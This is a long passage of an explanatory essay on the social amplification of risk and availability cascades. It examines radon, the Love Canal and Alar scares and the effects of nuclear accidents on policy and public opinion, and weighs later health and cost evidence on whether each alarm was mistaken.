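### Why some dangers get little attention

The 1988 paper named radon and smoking as examples of attenuation without explaining either in detail. Radon's attenuation is easy to explain with the four features of information. The gas seeps into houses without any accident to report. No one is to blame, so there is little dispute, and a basement is a less frightening image than a dump.

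Smoking is harder to explain, because by 1988 Americans had heard for decades that it kills, and that much information should have produced alarm. One possible explanation is that direct experience can reassure people, as Kasperson and colleagues noted about driving. Most smokers know others who have smoked for years without obvious harm. Another possible explanation is that tobacco companies had a financial incentive to play down the danger. A study of the American opioid crisis, summarised in the 2022 review, found that the framework gave too little weight to economic incentives.

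People need some attenuation, because nobody could function while paying full attention to every risk. But attenuation becomes dangerous when it delays needed protection. According to the opioid study, the muted public response to growing warning signs before 2011 allowed the crisis to become a national emergency.

Most research using the framework has been about amplification, although attenuation is just as common according to the 2022 review. Scares are probably easier to study because they leave more newspaper stories than dangers that few people mention.

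### A test on more than 100 hazard events

*The social amplification of risk: theoretical foundations and empirical applications* (Renn, Burns and colleagues, 1992) compared 128 hazard events to show that an event's impact on society depends on more than its physical consequences. It used data on physical harm, press coverage, public perceptions, public response, and social and economic impact. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) followed with a statistical model of 108 events, ranging from vaccine injuries and plane crashes to nuclear accidents, almost all of them in North America between 1976 and 1987.

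The measures in the follow-up came from different groups of people:

- A physicist, a chemist and a geographer agreed on ratings of the physical consequences, including how many people each event exposed and how many it harmed.
- A news database supplied the number of stories, how long coverage lasted, and how many days passed before half the stories had appeared.
- Students at the University of Oregon read a very short account of each event. They rated how far it suggested incompetent management and future danger, and what they would be willing to do about it.
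- Twelve specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics rated the political and economic impact.

Media coverage and public response were more closely related to social impact than the other measures. The number of casualties correlated only weakly with the students' perceptions and with what they said they would do. For example, they were highly motivated to act against a pesticide in food, but not to prevent deaths in the kind of car accident they had read about. The response was strongest when an event suggested that managers were incompetent and that more harm was likely, which supports the idea of signal value. With the other factors held constant, an event whose media coverage was one standard deviation above average had a social impact about a third of a standard deviation above average.

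This is good evidence that a death toll alone does not determine how much an event matters to society. It is weaker evidence of amplification, because the study could not test whether heavier coverage makes people more alarmed. All the students read equally short accounts, however much coverage an event had originally received, and many may have known nothing else about the event. They also reported only what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. The panel that judged the social impact may have remembered the coverage, which would make coverage and impact look more closely related than they were. Since the events came from the index of the *New York Times*, the sample excluded any hazard the newspaper had ignored, and so left out the most extreme cases of attenuation.

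### Whether there is a true signal to amplify

Kasperson and colleagues denied that a risk has a correct volume, but the word "amplification" suggests that it does, because an amplifier makes an existing signal louder. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip criticised the framework on this point in commentaries published with it in 1988. Rip asked whether calling a risk amplified was a value judgment or a claim that people had miscalculated. In its account of the dispute, the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* argues that without a scale, nobody can say how much attention is too much. Most of Britain agreed only after the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, that people had paid too little attention to the fire risk there.

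The objection matters because experts can underestimate a hazard, in which case a campaign to calm the public would be correcting the wrong people. Some of the framework's proponents seem to assume a correct level. Pidgeon, Kasperson and Slovic, introducing a book on the framework in 2003, wrote of "rectifying the misunderstandings" that surround scares, which implies that somebody has misunderstood something. But Slovic, who also co-wrote the 1988 paper, argues in *Science, Values, & Risk* that risk is inherently subjective.

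"Amplification" can mean either more talk about a risk or more actual harm. Attenuation may reduce the talk while increasing the harm, as with opioids. Larson and colleagues, in a reply from a vaccine study quoted by the Communication Initiative, distinguish changes to the signal, to people's perception and to the risk itself. This removes the ambiguity, but an analyst still needs a benchmark to compare perception with.

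In *Managing the social amplification of risk*, Busby and Onggo (2012) treated amplification as a judgment that one group makes about another, rather than a departure from a correct level. They drew on focus groups and interviews about animal diseases that can infect humans, with 73 people including farmers, vets, officials, journalists, mothers of young children and retired people. Each group tended to trust its own view and find reasons why others exaggerated or underplayed the danger. Busby and Onggo had expected the public to correct its first impressions with expert advice, but found no evidence of that. One group attributed the official reassurance after a 2007 bird flu outbreak at Holton, England, to a conspiracy between industry and government. Some people thought the media sensationalised bird flu, while virologists thought journalists played it down out of ignorance.

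Busby and Onggo then simulated two groups, such as a public and a risk manager, who repeatedly hear each other's assessments and adjust for the other's supposed bias. The groups' responses diverged much more than in a version without these subjective judgments. In more complex versions, anxiety stayed higher and economic activity lower even after the outbreak had ended. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, though the interviews make the basic one plausible.

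The 2022 review treats this approach as an answer to Rayner. However, an analyst who adopts it can say that two groups disagree about radon but not that either is wrong. In practice, the review still describes amplification as strong concern about hazards that experts consider relatively minor, and attenuation as weak concern about hazards that they consider relatively serious. Expert judgment is a workable baseline for radon, because experts largely agree about it, but not for a risk about which they are divided.

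### Whether the framework predicts anything

A disputed study can increase alarm, but mainly if people already fear the hazard. Direct experience can increase or reduce alarm. Because so many influences can push either way, an analyst can usually find some that fit whatever happened. Critics have therefore said that the framework is useful only after the event, if at all. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions. In their 2022 review, they describe it as a way to organise evidence and explore hypotheses, and state that it is not a predictive theory.

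A 2002 Environment Agency summary of a British government research programme reports three conditions that must all hold before public concern about a risk changes sharply. The issue must affect the interests of many people, someone must be to blame, and it must arouse an emotion such as fear. New Jersey's radon met the first condition but not the second, which fits the lack of concern. However, the researchers derived the conditions from past controversies, so a fair test would need predictions about new ones. It would also need an agreed sign that amplification has occurred, which researchers still lack, according to *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025).

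### What the media do to a signal

Murdock, Petts, Horlick-Jones and their co-workers studied British newspaper and television coverage of risk in the first half of 1999, and how the public responded to it. Their report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, *Social amplification of risk* (2001), says that people combined the coverage with their own experience and other sources of information. Calling newspapers "stations" suggests instead that they relay what they receive and that readers simply absorb it. In *After amplification* (2003), Murdock, Petts and Horlick-Jones described the media's role as a core question that the framework had left unresolved.

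The charge is somewhat unfair to the 1988 paper. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that a transmitter is also a new source, which rewrites messages to suit its own rules and what it thinks its audience wants. They also counted every reader as a station that interprets the news. But they said much less about why editors choose one story over another or who owns the newspapers.

Coverage probably has some effect on active readers too. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* (2018) describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh of attitudes to genetically modified food. Worrying but unpublished research findings led to a burst of coverage, and while it lasted, people saw more risk and less benefit in the food. When coverage declined, their sense of risk fell too, but they continued to see less benefit than before for at least a year. The timing suggests that coverage mattered,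 although people may have been reacting to the findings themselves, which they could hardly have learned about except through the coverage.

Ordinary people can distort a message as they pass it on, even when no journalists are involved. In an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain of ten. The messages became shorter, less accurate and less alike as they moved down the chain. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite the experiment as a case of social amplification.

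Social media have made the original picture of stations harder to apply. The 2022 review points out that anyone can now broadcast to strangers, and that platforms profit from outrage and use algorithms to decide which posts people see. If software chooses what spreads, the amplification is less social than the framework's name suggests. Wardman and Löfstedt, cited in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report for the European Food Safety Authority, argue that more posts do not necessarily mean more concern. The 2022 review also accepts that people can amplify a technology's benefits as well as its risks, which earlier work with the framework had mostly ignored.

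### How the two models differ

Both models can help explain the blockade at Vernon, but they cover different parts of it. Kuran and Sunstein's model is about why one resident after another came to oppose the dump, and whether each was sincere. Kasperson and colleagues included talking with peers among their seven steps, but did not distinguish residents who were convinced from those who were afraid to disagree.

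Kasperson and colleagues also did not distinguish a cascade from a common shock. If every resident had read the same report about the soil and become angry without influencing one another, they could still have described the result as social amplification, because the state's scientists, the newspaper and the residents had all altered the signal. Evidence of amplification in their sense is therefore not evidence of a cascade.

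The amplification framework is better than cascade theory for tracing what institutions do. It covers the state officials who chose the quarry, the reporters who wrote about it, and any later damage to house prices or trust in the government. Kuran and Sunstein also discussed officials, journalists and activists, but mainly as people who start a cascade, steer it or give in to it.

The framework also covers more kinds of under-reaction. An unavailability cascade can hide a danger if worried people fall silent one after another. But many homeowners in New Jersey seem never to have worried about radon. Attenuation includes both cases, although it does not explain by itself why either happened.

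Kuran and Sunstein's model accounts for error more clearly, since a cascade can leave everyone with a false belief. Kasperson and colleagues can report that residents and state experts disagreed about the soil, but their framework has no agreed baseline for judging who was mistaken. This is a serious limitation for AI extinction risk, on which specialists disagree, because an analyst cannot use the framework to judge whether the public worries too much or too little. Kuran and Sunstein's model allows for one side to be wrong, though finding out which takes evidence about AI.

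## Love Canal and Alar, and whether the alarm was mistaken

Calling a scare mistaken requires evidence about the hazard itself. Kuran and Sunstein thought they had such evidence for two American scares, one over Love Canal and the other over Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. They presented both as widespread errors that led to wasteful policy. Later research only partly supports them.

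### Love Canal

In the 1890s William T. Love dug a trench in Niagara Falls for a hydroelectric project that was never completed. From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,800 tons of waste in it, including pesticides and solvents. The company covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school opened at the edge of the dump in 1954, and by 1972 houses bordered it. People had complained of chemical smells since the late 1950s.

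The alarm at Love Canal began after very wet weather in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table and brought some of the waste to the surface. Local newspapers carried stories of burnt children, black sludge and undrinkable water, although the neighbourhood drank from the public supply, which the EPA considered safe. Officials ordered tests but did little to reassure anyone. Kuran and Sunstein suspected that the officials expected the fear to fade.

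Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read the stories in June 1978 and went door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and, in Kuran and Sunstein's terms, a leading availability entrepreneur. To keep the neighbourhood in the news, she appeared on national television and took two coffins, one of them child-sized, to the state capitol. She also urged residents to tell doctors about every possible symptom, even an increase from three pimples to five. Advice like that raises the number of reported illnesses whether or not anyone is sicker. Neighbours compared the air readings from their homes and passed on news to those who had missed meetings, which is good evidence that they influenced one another.

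In August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Gibbs demanded to know why the dump was safe for everyone else. Within weeks Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal at the state's expense, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

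Kuran and Sunstein described Whalen as responding to the outcry. But according to the *Love Canal Factpack* from the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, the campaign group Gibbs later founded, the state began testing basements and surveying those 239 families in March 1978, three months before she started campaigning. It found high levels of chemicals and more reproductive problems than expected. If so, Whalen had reasons to act besides the outcry. Residents who acted on a health commissioner's warning were also not simply copying their neighbours, though their protests may have contributed to the warning.

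Fear rose again in 1979, when Congress heard of very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease in the area. In May 1980 the *New York Times* put a leaked Justice Department study on its front page, which reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Outside scientists had not yet reviewed the study for the EPA. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

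Congress passed the Superfund law later that year to pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. The EPA had been drafting such a law before newspapers began covering Love Canal, but Kuran and Sunstein considered the publicity crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund.

They also argued that the alarm silenced doubters, because anyone who questioned the health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. But some scientists said within days of Carter's first declaration that people were overstating the danger, and an expert panel that Carey appointed in 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. The panel had little effect, perhaps because few people trusted the state by then.

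People who raised the alarm also faced pressure. Beverly Paigen, a biologist at a state cancer institute in Buffalo who had surveyed the residents' health, complained that the state health department obstructed her research after she spoke up. In *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, Clapp (2009) noted that residents' representatives had long suspected a politically motivated cover-up.

### The health of the people who lived there

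In 1999 Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They cited follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends, though their source for this was a booklet by a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless scares. They also cited extensive EPA sampling from 1982, which found no contamination in the evacuated area.

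New York State's health department had begun a much longer study in 1996, which followed 6,181 former residents. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found 304 cancers diagnosed between 1979 and 1996 among the 5,052 people it could include, about 5% fewer than expected from rates in the rest of the state. The margin of error runs from 17% below the expected number to 5% above it, which rules out a large overall rise in cancer in those years.

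Some cancers may have become more common at Love Canal. There were 23 cases of bladder cancer, where about 16 would be expected, and 12 of kidney cancer, where about 8 would be. Either excess could be chance, although other research has linked both cancers to chemicals like those in the dump.

*Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2008) found that the overall death rate was also close to the state average. The death rate from heart attacks was higher than in the rest of the state but no higher than elsewhere in the same county, which suggests a regional pattern. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and car accidents, were 41% higher than expected, and nearly twice as high as expected among women. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out direct effects of the chemicals or the effects of stress. If stress was to blame, the alarm and the evacuation may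 have caused some of those deaths.

The results for births are less reassuring. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, examined 1,799 births to women from the neighbourhood:

- Before the relocation, more of the babies arrived early than in the rest of the state, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Women who had lived there as children were more likely to have underweight babies before the relocation.
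- Fewer boys than expected were among the children conceived there.
- Boys born between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, but this could easily be chance.

Panic cannot explain most of the preterm births, because the study covered births from 1960 and the publicity started in the late 1970s. Smoking might explain some of them, since 71% of the adults the state interviewed in full had smoked at some time. Austin and colleagues also described tests on blood that the state had stored from the time of the crisis. People who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two of the dumped chemicals than people who lived farther away, so the contamination did reach people's bodies.

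The leaked chromosome study has held up much less well. Gensburg and colleagues pointed out that it used a few volunteers and no comparison group, and that the laboratory knew whose samples it was examining. A better-designed study compared residents with people from another neighbourhood in the county and found no excess of abnormalities, so the most influential Love Canal news story of 1980 was probably wrong.

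The state's study probably missed some harm. It covered about 95% of the people who lived there in the 1970s but only about 60% of those from the 1960s, and it left out cancers diagnosed before 1979. Half the group was under 50 when the study ended, too young for many cancers. Clapp, an environmental health researcher at Boston University, concluded that the full story was yet to come. *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, from Gibbs's organisation, the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, went further and accused the state of deliberately failing to assess the harm. The gaps do not show that the failure was deliberate, and Gensburg and colleagues had listed most of them themselves.

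### Alar

Alar kept apples on the tree until they were ripe, improved their colour and helped them last in storage. It did not control pests, though Kuran and Sunstein called it a pesticide and wondered whether its replacements would work as well against them. The concern was over UDMH, a chemical that forms when Alar breaks down, especially when producers heat apples to make juice or sauce. Small children consume a lot of both for their size.

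The EPA had known of the problem for years. Studies had found tumours in animals given UDMH, and the agency announced a special review in 1980 but did not start it until 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*. In 1985 the EPA drafted a ban. Its scientific advisers judged the animal studies too flawed to use for calculating a risk, so the agency instead cut the permitted doses and ordered Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new tests. The baby-food company Gerber had stopped accepting treated apples by 1986, according to NRDC's *All About Alar*. The share of the apple crop treated with Alar fell from 24% in 1985 to about 10% in 1988.

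*Intolerable Risk* (1989), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, then estimated the dangers to small children from 23 farm chemicals. Alar had the highest estimated risk. In February 1989 the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* presented the finding in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it. The actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign of mothers against pesticides. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

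By some estimates, apple purchases fell by as much as 60%. NRDC's history puts growers' losses at $100 million, while Kuran and Sunstein put them at $125 million or more in Washington State alone. In June, Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food, and in November it gave up its permits for all food uses, according to EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989).

Availability clearly played a part, and NRDC deliberately repeated its message to exploit it. There is less evidence that doubts were silenced. The government publicly called the NRDC report "gravely misleading", and the EPA countered it with a much lower figure, although Kuran and Sunstein reasoned that no official would want to seem soft on a danger to children. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the government's pesticide advisers had concluded in April 1989 that the data showed no risk to health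 (Hansard, 1989).

Many Americans stopped buying apples anyway. Some surely did so because their neighbours and their children's schools had, but a television programme with millions of viewers could also have frightened many people separately, which would make the reaction partly a response to a common shock. Giving up apples for a few weeks was an easy precaution that people could take without being convinced the apples were dangerous.

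### Why the estimates of Alar's risk differed

Kuran and Sunstein base their case that the Alar scare was mistaken on three estimates of the risk to a child: 1 in 4,200 from NRDC, 1 in 111,000 from the EPA at the time, and 1 in 250,000 from the EPA after it had more data. The EPA published its proposal to ban Alar on food, and the calculation behind it, in the Federal Register of 24 May 1989.

The EPA estimated the cancer risk by multiplying the potency of UDMH by the average person's daily dose. Potency here means the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day. The EPA derived it from Uniroyal's unfinished test on mice. After a year of drinking water with a high concentration of UDMH, 19 of 104 mice had blood-vessel tumours, compared with none of 88 untreated mice. The EPA used a formula to extrapolate from this high dose to the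 tiny doses in food, and took the upper end of the range of likely results, so the true risk might have been much lower.

The potency came to 0.88, and the average dose to about 0.000056 milligrams per kilogram per day. Multiplying the two gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000. This is more than five times the EPA figure that Kuran and Sunstein quoted, mainly because it covers a lifetime of eating treated food. Adding up the notice's single-year dietary risks for a bottle-fed infant's first year and the next five years gives about 1 in 73,000, which is closer to the quoted figure.

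| Estimate | Extra risk of cancer | Diet covered |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | First six years of life |
| EPA, 1989, quoted by Kuran and Sunstein | 1 in 111,000 | Childhood |
| EPA proposal, May 1989 | 1 in 20,000 | Average person's whole life |
| Sum of one-year risks in that proposal | 1 in 73,000 | First six years of life |
| EPA, later, quoted by Kuran and Sunstein | 1 in 250,000 | Childhood |

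NRDC's estimate was 26 times the EPA's, mainly because NRDC took its potency figure from one of the older mouse studies that the EPA's advisers had rejected. That figure was about ten times the EPA's. NRDC also used a newer diet survey, in which small children ate more fruit than in the EPA's survey from 1977–78, and a formula that gave extra weight to exposure early in life. Both of these choices were easier to defend than the potency figure. NRDC's estimate was of the number of children who would get cancer at any age because of what they ate before six. Kuran and Sunstein misread it as the number who would have cancer by age six.

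The EPA's own estimate also depended on contestable choices. The mice also developed lung tumours, and counting them would have raised the potency to 2.9, more than tripling the estimated risk. The agency left them out because that strain of mouse often gets lung tumours anyway. Another choice raised the estimate, since about half of the dose the EPA attributed to food was a theoretical allowance for residues in milk and meat, which surveys of food on sale had not detected.

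The completed studies roughly halved the EPA's estimate but did not change its conclusion. In 1992 the agency found that the risk from food in 1989 had been unreasonable, and its *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) still classed UDMH as a "probable human carcinogen", meaning that there was good evidence from animals but too little from people.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, a United Nations panel concluded that Alar does not cause cancer in mice and is not dangerous to people. Caroldi's *Daminozide* shows that the panel had three long-term studies of UDMH to assess in 1991, one in rats and two in mice. The panel and the EPA apparently disagreed less about the data than about what tumours at very high doses imply for people who eat apples. Uniroyal had argued that the highest doses would endanger the animals' lives regardless of cancer.

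### The verdict that Alar was a false alarm

The American Council on Science and Health (2009) called the Alar affair a "bogus health scare". The Council also published the booklet that Kuran and Sunstein relied on for Love Canal. A 1991 editorial in *Science* blamed a special interest group for a dubious report and a news organisation for failing to check it.

Two public-health scientists defended the alarm in the *Washington Post* in 1998, arguing that the case against Alar rested on "solid science". David Rall had directed the US government's environmental health institute, and Philip Landrigan had chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides in children's diets. Kuran and Sunstein mentioned their argument only in a footnote. The EPA's classification supports Rall and Landrigan's view that there was a hazard, but it does not support the figure of 1 in 4,200.

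Both sides cite the lawsuit that apple growers brought against CBS, but it does little to settle whether the alarm over Alar was mistaken. The growers lost because they could not prove that the broadcast's statements were false, which does not show that the statements were true.

The belief that Alar was a false alarm may itself have spread by repetition, with journalists copying one another much as the frightened shoppers had. Negin argued in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* that trade groups for the food and chemical industries had made the affair their rallying cry while lobbying for laws against criticising food. He counted 160 references to Alar in 80 articles published in 1995. Meadows, who cited the count, complained that journalists had accepted the false-alarm story without question.

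### What it takes to call a scare a mistake

Much of the disagreement over Alar comes from people judging different claims. NRDC's estimate of the risk was probably far too high, but the claim that the risk justified taking Alar off food is much better supported. The same is true of Love Canal, where the reported chromosome damage probably never happened, but there is some support for the broader fear that the dump could harm pregnancies.

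Whether the alarm was mistaken also depends on what the risks are compared with. Regulators often treat a lifetime cancer risk below about one in a million as negligible, and even the EPA's lowest estimate for Alar, from childhood exposure alone, was four times that. Kuran and Sunstein instead compared the risks with tobacco, which killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and by that standard both Alar and Love Canal look minor. Their comparison makes sense for dividing up a public health budget, but it is less useful to a parent deciding whether to buy apple juice, who can avoid the risk from Alar regardless of how many people smoke.

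A decision can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out to have been unnecessary. In August 1978 officials knew that chemicals from the dump were in the air of people's basements, and nobody could know the long-term effects. Moving the nearest families seems sensible on that evidence, and would still seem so if every later study had found nothing. The second evacuation is harder to defend, because it came days after press reports of a study that nobody had properly reviewed.

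Even an exaggerated claim can lead to a policy worth its cost. Kuran and Sunstein doubted that withdrawing Alar would pass any cost–benefit test, but the EPA had done one. It estimated the net cost to society of a ban at $18 million to $81 million. The cost was this low partly because Alar mostly improved the fruit's appearance and storage. With about 247 million Americans in 1989, the EPA's estimate of lifetime risk implies at most about 170 cancers a year. If the cost recurred annually, the ban would cost about $100,000 to $500,000 per cancer prevented. The true risk may have been much lower, but at a tenth of the estimate the ban would still have cost only $1 million to $5 million per cancer prevented.

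The scare is much harder to justify than the ban. Around nine in ten American apples had never been treated, yet their growers lost sales too. Apple sales had recovered to record levels by 1994, although some small farmers may have gone out of business first (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Kuran and Sunstein argued that there are cheaper ways to replace a chemical than causing a panic. That is true, but Alar was still on sale at the time of the scare, nine years after the EPA had announced its review.

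They argued that campaigns for better diets and less smoking would have saved far more lives than Superfund for less money, but they did not show how much such campaigns would achieve or that Congress would have paid for them instead. The health of one neighbourhood also does not settle whether a national clean-up law was worthwhile. Their better evidence on that question was an analysis by the economist Kip Viscusi, which concluded that hazardous waste sites in general pose almost no risk compared with many everyday dangers.

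Kuran and Sunstein anticipated such objections. They wrote that "nothing turns on the selected examples", and that a reader who thought the evidence justified a particular policy was disputing only their interpretation of that case. This is a fair defence of the cascade model, because a cascade can spread true beliefs as well as false ones.

Love Canal and Alar give only weak support to Kuran and Sunstein's claim that availability cascades often produce bad regulation. They chose cases that seemed to illustrate action without sound evidence, so the cases cannot show how often cascades end that way. Finding that out would take a sample of cascades chosen without regard to whether the alarm was justified.

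Their proposals for protecting regulators from public pressure also assume that someone can tell a mistaken scare from a justified one while it is happening. In the spring of 1989, during the Alar scare, the EPA had only interim results from the mouse studies. Scientists were still arguing about Alar nine years after it left the market, long after those studies were finished.

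## Nuclear power, and effects that outlast an accident

Apple sales recovered from the Alar scare within five years, but nuclear power in the United States has taken far longer to recover from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation, yet many people blame it for the industry's decline. That decline had started several years earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of it the accident caused.

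### The accident and its ripples

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in service for only 12 weeks when it began to malfunction at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, according to the journalist William Lanouette. A valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The building around the reactor contained almost all the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, estimated that the two million people in the area received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

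Nobody living nearby knew this at the time. Two days into the accident, the state governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. News reports warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode and blow the top off, which was impossible because the reactor vessel held almost no oxygen. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier, so many Americans already had a vivid story in mind.

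Kasperson and colleagues used the accident as one of their main examples of ripple effects. It devastated the utility that owned the plant, and the whole industry faced stricter rules and more opposition. The undamaged reactor next door, Unit 1, did not restart until 1985, according to Physics Today. Operators around the world stopped and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Starting up and shutting down are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation, so the checks may have added some danger. Kasperson and colleagues also suspected that the accident made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering, but they offered no measurements.

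In surveys over the next three years, most respondents expected one or two more such accidents in their lifetimes and thought that public trust in government and the utilities was still eroding. They nevertheless wanted nuclear plants to keep running, with better safeguards.

### Why people took it as a warning

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, drew on surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to face them. Two scales accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which depended on whether people could observe it, how new it was and how long the harm took to appear. Bicycles scored low on both scales, and nuclear power scored very high on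 both.

Even a small accident has high signal value when the hazard scores high on both scales. Slovic concluded that it can make sense to spend more on preventing such an accident than an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would justify, because the analysis leaves out most of the accident's costs.

After Three Mile Island, people had some reason to think that the industry was not fully in control. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the accident happened in March 1979. The industry had thus attenuated a warning about an accident that was later amplified outside it.

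A worse accident does not necessarily make people more pessimistic in every respect. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the 1986 disaster in Soviet Ukraine. Dread of nuclear power rose, but people also felt they knew more about the risk and rated it as less severe. The samples were too small and the second survey too early to show how long these changes lasted.

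### How much of the decline the accident caused

Orders for new American reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the accident was not what stopped Americans from building them. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979.

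The main problem was that utilities had overestimated demand for electricity, which grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s but by only about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Utilities usually want enough plants to exceed peak demand by 15% to 20%, but the surplus had reached 35% by 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Interest rates of around 20% at the start of the 1980s also made it very expensive to borrow for projects that would earn nothing for a decade. Some builders had started work with only 10% of the design finished and then had to make expensive changes. A 1978 law let independent companies compete to supply power, which moved the risk of cost overruns from customers to investors.

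By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, which made up nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. They had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled ones.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. Reactors started in 1973 and 1974 took especially long to build, perhaps because they were just far enough along in 1979 for the new rules to force changes. But they concluded that the other causes together mattered more, and that nobody will ever know the exact shares. Their 40% figure does not mean that the accident caused the other 60% of cancellations, since the surplus of power plants and the high interest rates were at their worst in the years just after the accident.

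It is hard to separate economics from fear, though. Time blamed the rising costs partly on tighter regulation, and reported that safety and environmental concerns had helped stretch the average building time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. There had also been signals of risk before Three Mile Island, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the defection of three General Electric engineers to antinuclear groups. Public alarm may therefore have caused some of the cost increases that came before the accident. The order figures rule out the accident as the main cause of the collapse, but they are consistent with a slower amplification of the risk that was already under way.

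### The health cost of burning coal instead

Closing a reactor removes one risk but can increase another. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, shut two nuclear plants after the NRC had tightened inspections in response to Three Mile Island. In a 2017 study, the economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, and that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places where coal pollution rose most.

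Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In a 2022 article, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this decision cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution. They used hourly data to model how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how many people the extra pollution killed and put a monetary value on each life.

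Each step adds uncertainty. An earlier version of the work put the cost at $12 billion a year and the deaths at about 1,100, so reasonable changes in method can change the total substantially. That version also found that the harm far exceeded any estimate of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal.

The same calculation would not work for most of the reactors that American utilities cancelled. Germany shut down reactors whose electricity people were using, so other sources had to replace it. Many of the cancelled American reactors would have produced power that nobody needed at the time, so cancelling them did not force anyone to burn more coal in the 1980s.

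### The same news in different countries

The Fukushima accident made headlines around the world, but governments reacted very differently. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept its reactors running. Japan shut down its entire fleet, but restarts have since become common there, according to Breakthrough Energy's *New horizons for nuclear power on the banks of Lake Michigan*.

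Kuran and Sunstein would expect something like this, since they thought small chance events could lead similar countries to opposite views of nuclear power.

But the countries also differed in ways that had nothing to do with cascades. France has little coal or gas, and its state-owned utility kept building through the 1980s even as its costs rose, while American utilities and investors could stop building. Koomey and Hultman point out that reactors also became more expensive in Germany and Britain, without any accident like Three Mile Island. National energy policies cannot show that opinion had several stable states. That would take evidence that people in each country changed their minds, or hid their doubts, because of what others said.

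### Support recovers and reactors reopen

American support for nuclear power has risen sharply in the 2020s. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reported that 59% of adults favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% five years earlier. In March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). That was the highest share since Gallup first asked the question in 2013.

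Fear of nuclear power persists. Safety was the most common reason opponents gave Pew for their view, and 53% of Americans still opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001 (Gallup, 2026).

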